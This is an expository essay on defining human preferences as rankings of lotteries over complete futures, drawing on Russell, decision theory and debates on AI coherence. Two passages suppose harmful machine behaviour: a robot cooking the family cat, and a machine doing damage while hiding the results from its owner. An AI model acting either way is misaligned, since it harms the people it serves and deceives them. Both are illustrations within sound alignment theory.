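# Defining human preferences as rankings of probability distributions over complete futures

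## What it means to rank whole futures

In economics and decision theory, a person has a preference when they rank one option above another or rank the two as equal. The options are usually narrow, such as tea and coffee, and the rest of the world is left unstated. In a more demanding use of the word, the options are entire futures of the world, along with gambles among those futures, so the comparison includes everything the person might care about. The mathematics behind this wider notion dates mostly from the middle of the twentieth century. More recently, the notion has been used in artificial intelligence to describe what people want from machines.

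In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) stated the idea as a thought experiment. A person watches two films, each showing a life they might go on to lead, in so much detail that watching it is like living it. The person then says which life they prefer, or that they are indifferent. Russell calls such preferences "all-encompassing" because they cover whatever the person might care about, however far ahead it lies. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) described human objectives more technically as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A complete future is a full description of how the world goes from now on, including the order of events.

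In a note at the back of the book, Russell connects the films to the lotteries. He concedes that nobody can really watch the films. People have only brief labels to choose from, such as "librarian" or "coal miner", and choosing between these two means comparing two probability distributions over complete futures, one beginning in the library and the other in the mine. Both distributions are based on the assumption that the person makes the best choices they can from then on.

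### Why Russell wants so wide a notion

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. In *Human Compatible*, he asks the reader to picture a domestic robot looking after hungry children while their parent works late. The refrigerator is empty, and the robot might cook the family's cat because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value.

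The robot in this story was right that the parent prefers fed children to hungry ones, other things being equal. But cooking the cat does not leave other things equal. Of the two futures available, the parent prefers the one with a late dinner and a live cat to the one with a fed family and a dead cat. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Russell, uses King Midas to make the same point. Midas preferred gold to what he had, but his wish for everything he touched to turn to gold also applied to his food and his daughter.

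According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell thinks nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in an objective, or even know what the right ones are. On this view, designers couldn't fix the objective just by adding a clause about pets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that the standard model would be fine as a special case if people could specify objectives completely and correctly, but he thinks that unlikely.

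Under Russell's proposal, the machine has to serve a person's ranking of complete futures without knowing what it is, so nobody needs to write the ranking out and install it. A robot that is unsure how its owner ranks complete futures can represent the possibility that the cat might matter, which a robot with an objective about hunger alone cannot. Russell reports that the unsure robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it does not know. The wide definition specifies what the robot is uncertain about, but it does not by itself save the cat, since the robot could still be badly mistaken about how likely the owner is to mind.

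Russell also prefers the word "preferences" to "values". Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage in which Russell explains that "value" as a technical term means roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", whereas most readers take it to be about morality. He has in mind billions of predictive models, one for each person, rather than a single approved list of human values.

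### Rankings, lotteries and utility

A preference relation, written A ≽ B, means that a person finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A; if both hold, the person is indifferent. The relation is a ranking if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, should prefer sausage to pineapple. The film test has completeness built in because the viewer can prefer either film or be indifferent, but cannot answer "I cannot compare them".

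A ranking of this kind contains only an order. Sausage, plain and pineapple could carry the numbers 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, and the order would be the same. The distances between the numbers start to matter when the options include lotteries. In *Human Compatible*, Russell begins with two bets, a 20 percent chance of $10 and a 5 percent chance of $100. Multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results gives a bet's probability-weighted average, or expected value, which is $2 for the first bet and $5 for the second. A gambler who repeatedly takes the bet with the higher average ends up with more money.

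The rule of averaging money goes wrong for large sums, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli noticed in the eighteenth century. Russell gives the example of choosing between a certain $10,000,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected value is one dollar higher, but hardly anyone would take it. Bernoulli proposed averaging utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person, instead of money. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a sure ten million, and they answered about 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and ten million dollars has a utility of 1, indifference at 50 percent means that half the utility of a billion equals 1, so a billion has a utility of 2. A hundred times the money is worth only twice as much to these students, and the 1 percent gamble has an expected utility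 of 0.02, compared with 1 for the sure thing.

The same arithmetic applies when the prizes are futures. A utility function u assigns a number to each future f, and a lottery L that yields future f₁ with probability p₁, f₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the value

U(L) = p₁u(f₁) + p₂u(f₂) + … + pₙu(fₙ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library leads to a quiet life (utility 50) with probability 0.9 and to a brilliant one (utility 100) with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 45 + 10 = 55. Suppose also that the mine leads to a hard life (utility 40) with probability 0.6 and to a good one (utility 70) with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is 24 + 28 = 52, which is lower than the library's, so the person should become a librarian.

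As with the students, the numbers come from the preferences. If a person's preferences among lotteries obey a few axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, some utility function represents those preferences. Having a utility function doesn't imply being selfish or caring about money. Russell points out that a person who wants only to reduce the suffering of others has one too, with great weight on other people's well-being.

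### From a basket of goods to a complete future

Textbook consumer theory starts with a bundle of goods, a list of quantities such as two pizzas and one bottle of wine. Ranking bundles is harder than choosing between pizza and salad, because the person has to know how many salads would make up for one pizza. The answer depends on what else is in the bundle, since a third pizza is worth less than a first. The theory holds everything else fixed, including the date and the weather.

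The economist Gérard Debreu included much of that background in the definition of the goods themselves. In *Theory of Value* (1959), a commodity has a physical description, a date and a place, so pizza in Berkeley tonight and pizza in Paris next year are different commodities with different prices. He then added an uncertain event, so that an umbrella in London on Friday if it rains is a different commodity from the same umbrella if it stays dry. A hundred kinds of goods, 365 dates, 50 places and 10 possible events make 18,250,000 commodities, and a bundle of them is a plan for everything the person will consume in every eventuality.

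To rank such plans, a person must weigh this year against next year and rain against sunshine. The second comparison depends on both taste and belief. Someone who would trade two umbrellas delivered only if it is dry for one delivered only if it rains may think rain is likely, or may just have no use for an umbrella in the sun. Debreu saw this as an advantage, because his theory could handle uncertainty without any concept of probability. A lottery over futures, by contrast, includes a probability for each future, and somebody has to supply those probabilities.

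Debreu's list is long, but it includes only goods and services, and each person in his model ranks only their own consumption. The list leaves out a neighbour's grief and the survival of a forest that the person will never visit. One could add a cat being alive on Friday as another commodity, but that would mean going back to listing everything that matters, a task Russell thinks nobody can finish.

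A complete future leaves nothing out, so there is no list to finish. It includes how a result comes about, which people care about. In another of his notes, Russell imagines someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B but cannot reach A alone, and would rather have B than get A with a machine's help. These preferences would look contradictory if the only options were "A" and "B", but "A with help" and "A without help" are different options when described as complete futures. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell applies this idea to human autonomy. He says a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as a parent does with a child, because people do not want to end up enfeebled.

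A person ranking whole futures can no longer say "other things being equal" about anything. They have to judge each future as a whole, including all the ways its parts affect one another. A hundred independent yes-or-no questions about how the world will go distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ futures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The ranking can therefore exist only as a disposition to say which of two futures the person would prefer if shown both, because no one carries around a finished list.

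Russell thinks it reasonable to suppose that adults have such dispositions, and that they are roughly consistent. He grants that people cannot act rationally on them. Even in chess, with its tiny board and clear rules, people cannot find the right moves. He attributes this to the difficulty of the decision rather than a defect in the preferences, because a chess player knows that winning is better than losing. This defence works for chess, where the outcomes are easy to rank and only the moves are hard to find, but it is less convincing for lives, because comparing two films, each decades long, is itself an enormous task for the same slow brain that misplays chess. Russell also makes a weaker claim, that if the aim is only to prevent catastrophe, people need only recognise a catastrophic future when someone spells it out for them.

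### One life or the whole world

Russell moves between films of a person's own life and futures of the universe, which cover much more. The films in *Human Compatible* show lives "you might lead", but on the same page he writes that people's preferences extend to their children and grandchildren, and to others living now or in the future. The 2022 phrase "complete futures" doesn't refer to any particular person's life.

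Two futures could be identical until a woman dies at ninety, after which her grandchildren flourish in one and starve in the other. The film of her life would be the same in both, so on a strict reading of the test she must be indifferent between them, but very few grandmothers would be. The same problem arises with anything she never finds out about, such as a friend's secret betrayal. One could extend the films to cover these things, since Russell asks for "breadth", but they would then no longer be films of her life.

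A machine that served only a person's preferences about their own experience could do any amount of damage, as long as it hid the results from them. Only the wide reading, in which people rank futures of the world, rules this out.

But the wide reading has an awkward feature of its own. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which tries to define preferences in terms of a physical description of the world, addresses it in a footnote. Suppose a history of the universe contains two physically identical people who live at different times. If the utility function depends only on what the history contains, neither can want their own happiness without equally wanting the other's. To allow ordinary self-interest, the description has to mark which of the two is doing the ranking.

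The widening has no obvious stopping point. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), a paper on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the only limit decision theory sets on what people care about is that it be real. If that interpretation is right, someone could care about the whole branching universe and not just the branch they will see. At the opposite extreme, the paper describes a person who cares only that something happens tomorrow. This person ranks all futures equally, so long as there is one, and for them uncertainty about tomorrow disappears.

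### Four tests for a good definition

The definition ranks complete futures for the sake of coverage, which requires that if a person cares about something, two futures that differ in that respect count as different options. Everyday preferences don't meet this requirement, and neither do preferences over films of one's own life. Complete futures meet it almost by construction, as long as the description says who the person is.

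The ranking must also be mathematically consistent at any one moment, though it can change over time as people's preferences do. Russell gives the example of a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot serves, the customer would rather have another. The robot can still satisfy the consistent part of these preferences, because the customer prefers any of the three pizzas to none. Much existing engineering depends on people's preferences being largely consistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several standard methods that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments of its output.

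The definition also has to guide choice. People choose between acts, such as taking a job, and never between complete futures, so they need a way to use the ranking to compare acts. This doesn't always require a calculation. Russell describes a cyclist with no brakes who can hit one wall at ten miles per hour or another at twenty. If the cyclist prefers milder injuries, and more speed makes injuries above any given level more likely, then the slower crash has the higher expected utility, whatever the exact probabilities and utilities are. Choosing between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner is much harder, because neither career is better in every respect.

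Finally, a machine can serve a person's ranking only if someone other than that person can learn it. Russell holds that a preference with no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice is probably meaningless. This condition is easy to meet because hypothetical choices count, even a choice between two impossible films. Evidence from actual choices is scarcer and less reliable. For example, an observer who assumed perfect play would wrongly conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell's admission that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty". The more a ranking covers, the less any single choice reveals about it, so two people who order the same pizza may disagree about nearly everything else in the future.

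## Choosing what the ranking compares

Russell ranks complete futures, but ranking world states, which are full descriptions of the world at one moment, would involve far fewer items. If the world can be in any of ten states at each of twenty moments, there are ten states to rank but 10²⁰ futures. Ranking futures is worth the extra work only if people care about things that no single world state contains.

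### What a snapshot leaves out

Suppose a woman promises her dying father that she will burn his diaries unread. In one future she does. In another she reads every page, tells nobody and then burns them. A century later she is dead and the ashes are gone, so the final world states are alike in every respect that mattered to her. If she ranked only final states, she would have to be indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it. She would also have to be indifferent between a candidate winning an election by an honest count and winning it by a rigged count that nobody ever discovers.

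She could instead value the state of the world at every moment and add up the values. The sum would include the value of the afternoon she spent reading. But a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If three decades of a life are worth 2, 5 and 8, the total is 15 whether the life improves or declines, and many people would much prefer the one that improves.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a writer who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any single year isn't enough to determine whether the writer has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Scoring each year and adding up the scores doesn't help much either, because missing one year gives 999 out of 1,000, which looks like near-success, although the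 writer wanted an unbroken run. Ngo credits another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, with the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

A defender of world states could reply that a full snapshot includes memories, documents and every other trace of the past. In an extreme version of this reply that Ngo considers, the exact state of the universe might in principle contain enough information to reconstruct everything that came before, because the laws of quantum mechanics seem to be reversible. He sets this aside because he is concerned with events on an ordinary scale, and adds that if the reply worked, a ranking of states would have every problem that a ranking of futures has. Adding a perfect log of events to each state has the same effect, because states with different logs then represent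 different pasts.

Some reinforcement learning theorists have also moved from comparing states to comparing whole sequences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over probability distributions on histories and requires an additional axiom for the reward to depend only on the latest step.

### When the person finds out

Economists found a related gap in the 1970s. They represented futures as streams of consumption, which list what a person consumes in each period. A lottery over streams doesn't specify when the person learns which stream they will get. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed axioms for the preferences of people who care about when they find out.

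Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, give the example of a doctoral student who is about to spend a fully paid month in France. The examiners have graded his exams but not announced the results, and he can find out before he leaves or when he comes back. Suppose he is equally likely to have passed or failed. Whenever he finds out, he has a one-half chance of a month in France followed by a good career, and a one-half chance of a month in France followed by a worse one. Both options give the same lottery over consumption streams, so a ranking of such lotteries can't put one above the other. Yet some students would want to know before leaving and others would prefer not to, and Chew and Epstein see nothing irrational in either preference.

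Kreps and Porteus handle the student's case by letting him rank lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries. His prize is a known grade if he opens the envelope before leaving, and a lottery over grades that stays unresolved for a month if he waits. To value each option, he averages the utilities of the grades still possible during the holiday, applies a function Φ to that average, and then averages the results over what he might learn before leaving.

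Suppose a pass is worth 10, a fail is worth 0, and Φ(x) = x². Finding out early gives ½ × 10² + ½ × 0² = 50. Finding out late gives Φ(5) = 25, so he opens the envelope. With Φ(x) = √x, finding out early gives about 1.58 and finding out late about 2.24, so he leaves it shut. In general, as Chew and Epstein explain, a person prefers early news if Φ bends upwards and late news if it bends downwards. If Φ is a straight line, he is indifferent.

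The alternative is to keep plain lotteries and describe the futures better. A complete future includes the student's state of mind as well as his meals, so a month in France spent knowing the result differs from a month spent wondering about it. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, support this approach mathematically. Their first example is an employee who may be promoted in several years. Learning the answer now would help her decide how much to save. Even if she could neither save nor borrow, she might still want to know, perhaps because she could buy different furniture or prepare herself mentally. Ergin and Sarver prove that any preference for early news that satisfies their other axioms can be represented as if the person takes some action, unseen by the economist, after hearing the news and before the outcome arrives.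 Such a preference can therefore be modelled as the result of an action missing from the description of the futures, although the theorem doesn't establish that the person really takes one in every case.

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask readers to imagine that their lifetime consumption is already fixed but unknown to them, and then ask whether they would pay to learn it now, even though knowing it couldn't help them plan. *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) uses the term "pure psychic preference" for the taste that Kreps and Porteus allow, and distinguishes it from wanting early news about income, which is useful for planning. Anyone with this preference presumably feels something while waiting, and that feeling belongs in a complete future.

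Plain lotteries seem to be enough for complete futures, provided that each future specifies what the person knows and when. Lotteries over lotteries are still necessary for someone who cares about when chance settles a matter even if no event, thought or feeling in any future would be different. Such people may be rare, but anyone who ignores them and compares plain lotteries has already accepted part of the case for averaging. Chew and Epstein prove that if a person is indifferent to timing, does not reverse plans later and has preferences without sudden jumps, their ranking of later lotteries must follow expected utility.

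### How finely to describe a future

Writing the date of the exam news into the future splits one option into two. The same can be done with any detail, and it isn't obvious where to stop. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), imagined a husband finishing an omelet for which his wife has already broken five good eggs. If he throws away the sixth egg without looking at it, the result is either a five-egg omelet or a five-egg omelet with a good egg wasted. Savage counts these as different consequences, but Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, treats them as one because nobody can perceive the difference. Karni wants independent observers to be able to agree on what happened, so that they can settle a bet on it. That makes sense for bets, but it would be a bad rule for complete futures, because a betrayal known only to the betrayer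 would be left out of the comparison.

Splitting options can also make seemingly irrational preferences consistent. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) retells the philosopher John Broome's story of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, which breaks transitivity. The circle disappears if "home" counts as two options. From best to worst, he ranks home after turning down Rome, then Rome, then the mountains, then home after turning down the mountains.

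Filipović's other character, Herb, is harder to sympathise with. He wants only a high return on his investment, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes his preferences transitive too. The same method removes any cycle of preferences, so if people can split options without limit, no pattern of choices violates transitivity.

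### Why every way of behaving maximises some utility function

Complete futures make the problem more general, because they include the person's own acts. Take any fixed way of behaving, and write it as a rule π that specifies what the person does next after every possible course of events. If the person sometimes tosses a coin to decide, count the way the coin lands as one of the events. Now define a utility function over complete futures:

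u(f) = 1 if the person follows π throughout f, and u(f) = 0 otherwise.

Someone who follows π ends up in a future with utility 1 whatever the rest of the world does, so their expected utility is 1. No future has a utility above 1, so no lottery can do better, and following π maximises expected utility. Anyone who departs from π with positive probability has an expected utility below 1.

Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home whenever it rains and carries it whenever it is dry. If we assign utility 1 to "rain, no umbrella" and "dry, umbrella", and 0 to the other two futures, his habit maximizes expected utility. With a 30 percent chance of rain, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, while always carrying the umbrella scores 0.7 and never carrying it scores 0.3.

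Shah used this construction to criticise the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning that they will appear to maximise some expected utility. Some readers concluded that advanced AI systems must therefore pursue goals, with the dangers that brings. Shah replied that a robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to futures containing exactly those twitches. Concluding that a system will pursue goals requires a further premise, such as one about what kinds of system people will want to build. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace accepted the observation about utility functions but argued that there is still a pressure towards coherence, and with it towards pursuing goals.

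Ngo largely agrees with Shah, and asks whether coherence would be a meaningful constraint if preferences ranked world states instead. He considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she is ranking cities, her preferences are circular, and she has spent $150 to end up where she started, but if she is ranking whole futures, she may simply like round trips. Even ranking world states doesn't make her inconsistent, because she never returns to quite the same state. She is older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt. An observer can call her inconsistent only by deciding that these differences don't count, and no theorem determines which differences count. Ngo later added a note saying that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

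A ranking of futures still has content, even though all this limits what an observer can conclude from behaviour. Behaviour shows only what a person does in the situations they meet, while a ranking covers every pair of lotteries, including pairs that nobody will ever face. If the man with the umbrella watched films of all four futures, he might say that he would much rather be dry in the rain. The function with the ones and zeros would then fit his behaviour without representing his preferences, and he would simply have a bad habit. An observer who had only a record of his mornings could not tell whether he was acting from habit or preference, but Russell's definition also counts hypothetical choices as evidence, so the construction does not refute it.

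Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, uses hypothetical choices of this kind as a test. Maurice can never choose between the mountains and "home after turning down Rome", because if the mountains are on offer and he stays at home, he has turned down the mountains, not Rome. But he can imagine the choice, and if he would still pick the mountains, his preferences are inconsistent even after the split. Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test too, by having the matching hypothetical preferences. That is true, but it is a defect only if the axioms are supposed to rule out strange tastes. Someone who wants to serve Herb needs his preferences to be consistent, even if they aren't sensible.

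Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects on more practical grounds that Dreier's test makes Maurice check a large number of impossible comparisons before anyone will accept his own description of his options. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of options, and there are a great many options when the options are complete futures.

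### Broome's rule and its price

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed a stronger restriction, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home when he could go to the mountains really is cowardly, and cowardice makes the outcome worse, Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes. Herb presumably may not split "Fiat", so his preferences remain circular and irrational. The rule also blocks the construction with ones and zeros, because conforming to an arbitrary pattern of behaviour is not in itself a reason to prefer a future.

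To apply the rule, however, we must already know which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, not single ones. Broome argued against them, concluding in a passage that Mamou quotes that a moderate follower of Hume must "become extreme or cease to be a Humean". The moderate must either allow every pattern of choices or accept that reason rules out some individual preferences.

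It is also hard to say when the rule allows a split. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that, if he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. If feeling silly justifies a split, it's unclear why Herb's hatred of certain shares doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. Filipović suspects that Broome would need a list of rationally permitted feelings. If feeling silly is not on the list, Maurice could reasonably ask what he gains by ignoring something that matters to him.

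Broome's rule seems unsuited to a definition meant to include everything a person cares about, because whoever applied it would have to decide which of the person's concerns count. Someone applying it who believes that nothing can wrong the dead might treat the future in which the woman burns her father's diaries unread as the same as the one in which she reads them first. Her ranking would then no longer reflect her promise.

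Mamou would let the person making the choice decide how to describe the options. In Mamou's view, decision theory already assumes that the description contains everything relevant to that person, and a separate theory should deal with what makes a description good. Filipović replies that Herb finds his comparisons very relevant, so the description would include them too. Filipović suggests that we instead stop splitting options and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life. That may suit everyday preferences, but it isn't available to someone ranking complete futures, who has already split the options as finely as possible.

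### Whether a description can be complete

The phrase "as finely as possible" raises a mathematical difficulty. In a 1995 paper, the philosopher David Kaplan derived a contradiction from some natural assumptions about possible worlds, and his argument also applies to complete futures. Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, and some decision theorists treat these sets as what people rank. If there are K complete futures, there are 2ᴷ sets of futures, and so 2ᴷ propositions. Georg Cantor proved that 2ᴷ is larger than K, even when K is infinite.

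Now suppose that for every proposition there is a possible future in which a certain person, at noon tomorrow, wants that proposition to be true and wants nothing else. Each proposition requires a different future, so there must be at least 2ᴷ futures, but there are only K. Adding futures doesn't help, because there are always more propositions than futures. For example, three futures give eight propositions, which would require at least eight futures, which would give at least 256 propositions.

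David Lewis, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), answered that not every set of worlds can be the content of a thought, because the worlds in most sets have nothing in common that a mind could grasp. This looks right for human beings. A hundred yes-or-no questions distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ futures, which gives 2^(2¹⁰⁰) propositions, far more than the number of distinct states a brain could be in. The assumption of one possible desire for each proposition is therefore false. But the reply works here because somebody has fixed the hundred questions in advance. The futures are complete relative to that list, and a person may later discover that the list was wrong.

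Karni describes a mild form of this discovery. In his framework, a state of the world specifies the consequence of each available action. With two actions and three possible consequences, there are 3² = 9 states. If someone discovers a fourth consequence, there are 4² = 16. If they discover a third action instead, there are 3³ = 27, and each of the old states divides into three. In both cases the old descriptions still make sense, and the person only has to add to them.

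Peter de Blanc examined a more disruptive case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent may have a utility function defined over the objects and states in its model of the world, and then replace that model with a better one that doesn't contain them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the old utility function is not defined over the new states.

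People have had such crises too. Before mechanical ventilators existed, someone could rank futures by whether a relative was alive without saying whether that meant a beating heart or a working brain, because when one failed the other soon followed. Ventilators let the heart keep beating after the brain had died, and a person who had given 100 to "alive" and 0 to "dead" had no number for that condition.

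De Blanc proposes looking for a translation between the two models under which their states change in similar ways over time. He worked this out for small models with finitely many states. A new state can correspond partly to several old ones, in which case its utility is a weighted average of theirs. If the patient on the ventilator translated as 20 percent "alive" and 80 percent "dead", the new state would be worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. But similar behaviour over time may have little to do with what the person cares about. The patient will never wake up, which resembles death, and has a pulse, which resembles life. Deciding which resemblance matters requires a new value judgement. One could ask the person to rank the new futures, but their answer would not be derived from the old ranking.

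A complete description of the world can also leave out which person in it is doing the ranking. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* touched on this in its footnote about two physically identical people. Lewis gave the standard treatment in "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*" (1979). He imagined two gods who live in the same world and each know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further fact about the world would tell him.

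Another example shows how this affects a ranking. Two sisters, Anna and Beth, wake up in hospital with no memory of who they are. A doctor truthfully tells them both everything that will ever happen, including that Anna will recover fully and Beth will lose a leg. Each sister then knows the complete future but not which sister she is, so she can still hope that she is Anna. A ranking that assigns the future a single utility leaves out this hope, because both sisters already know which future will happen.

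The solution is to rank centred worlds, which mark a particular person and time as "me" and "now". A complete future already begins now, so only the person needs to be marked. Suppose a patient who cares only about herself assigns a utility of 1 to this future if she is Anna and 0 if she is Beth. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her expected utility is 0.5. A sister who cared equally about both of them would assign the two centred futures the same utility, so learning her own name wouldn't change her ranking. Centring multiplies the number of items to rank by the number of people someone thinks they might be, which is one for nearly everyone.

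## Turning the ranking into a utility function

Of the four axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, completeness and transitivity only make a person's preferences a ranking. The other two are about mixtures. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that leads to lottery A with probability p and to lottery C otherwise. Independence requires that for any lotteries A, B and C, and any p greater than 0 and less than 1,

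A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two coins. Both have the same chance of landing heads and both give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the choice of coin makes no difference on tails.

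Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then the person is indifferent between B and the mixture pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares two such functions to two sentences with the same meaning, such as "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and its passive form. A utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself, because another function that represents the same preferences can give the same future any other number.

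### Finding the numbers

The proof also gives a method for measuring utility. If there are finitely many futures, the best can be assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of a future M in between is the probability p at which the person finds M as good as a gamble that yields the best future with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and independence makes it unique, because it implies that a higher chance of the best future is always preferable to a lower one.

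Bowling and colleagues search for the break-even chance by repeated halving. If the person prefers M to a 50 percent chance of the best future, the next offer is 75 percent. If they still prefer M, the next is 87.5 percent. If they prefer the gamble at 87.5 percent, the next is 81.25 percent. Ten questions narrow the answer to within a tenth of a percentage point. If the break-even chance is 80 percent, M has a utility of 0.8.

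Suppose the person must choose between a 50 percent chance of the best future and a 60 percent chance of M, with the worst future otherwise in both cases. Since M is as good as an 80 percent chance of the best future and a 20 percent chance of the worst, by independence, we can replace M with that gamble. The second option then gives a 48 percent chance of the best future (0.6 × 0.8), so the person should choose the first. The same substitution works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes. Replacing every future with its equivalent gamble leaves one overall chance of the best future, which equals the lottery's expected utility.

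A different scale gives the same answer. If the best future is worth 100 and the worst −20, M is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) = 76. The 50 percent gamble is then worth 40 and the 60 percent gamble 37.6. On both scales, the step from the worst future to M is four times as large as the step from M to the best. The person's preferences determine ratios like this one, but not the choice of scale.

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.8 treats a two-stage lottery as a single draw, which is safe only if the futures already include what the person knows and when they know it.

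The endpoints can be any two futures, not just the best and worst possible, as long as the person prefers one to the other. A future better than the upper endpoint gets a number above 1, as a billion dollars did for Russell's students.

### When there are too many futures

The utility function exists even though nobody could answer ten questions about each of 2¹⁰⁰ futures. Mathematical problems start when there are infinitely many futures, as there are if time or money can take any value in a range.

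A man might care first about how long a certain forest survives, and care about how much money he leaves his children only when two futures are exactly equal in that respect. His ranking is lexicographic, meaning that it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It is complete and transitive, yet no assignment of numbers to futures reproduces it. For each survival time, he prefers a large legacy to a small one, so those two futures must have different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different survival times could not overlap, because he prefers any longer survival to any shorter one. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as survival times. But all the fractions can be put in an endless numbered list, and Cantor proved that no such list can include every point on a line segment,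 or therefore every possible survival time.

Debreu found the condition that such a ranking fails. Numbers can represent a complete and transitive ranking if and only if there is a list of futures, possibly endless, such that whenever the person strictly prefers f to g, some future on the list is no better than f and no worse than g. Theorists usually assume a kind of continuity, in which a small enough change to a future never reverses a strict preference. This guarantees that such a list exists for the sets of futures they work with. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, assumes continuity for people who compare whole life paths, including the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one. The man with the forest violates continuity because he prefers the large legacy to the small one but would switch if the forest in the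 large-legacy future died a millisecond earlier.

This continuity is about small changes in futures, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom is about small changes in probability. Their axiom can fail with only three futures. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Suppose the three futures are a splendid life, a dull life and this catastrophe. Continuity requires some mixture of the splendid life and the catastrophe to be as good as the dull life. No mixture is, because the person prefers the mixture if the chance of catastrophe is zero and the dull life if the chance is any higher.

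Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences of this kind still have a utility function if they satisfy the other three axioms, but it gives each lottery a list of numbers instead of one. The person compares the lists in dictionary order. For the catastrophe, Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough. The person compares lotteries by the probability of avoiding the catastrophe and, if that is tied, by the expected utility of everything else.

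But ties will be rare. Someone with these preferences would choose a dull life with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe over a splendid life with a two-in-a-million chance. If the catastrophe were their own death, they would hardly ever be willing to cross a road to see a friend. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. Most people who call an outcome infinitely bad probably mean that they would accept only a very small chance of it, which is compatible with continuity.

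### Which sets of futures have probabilities

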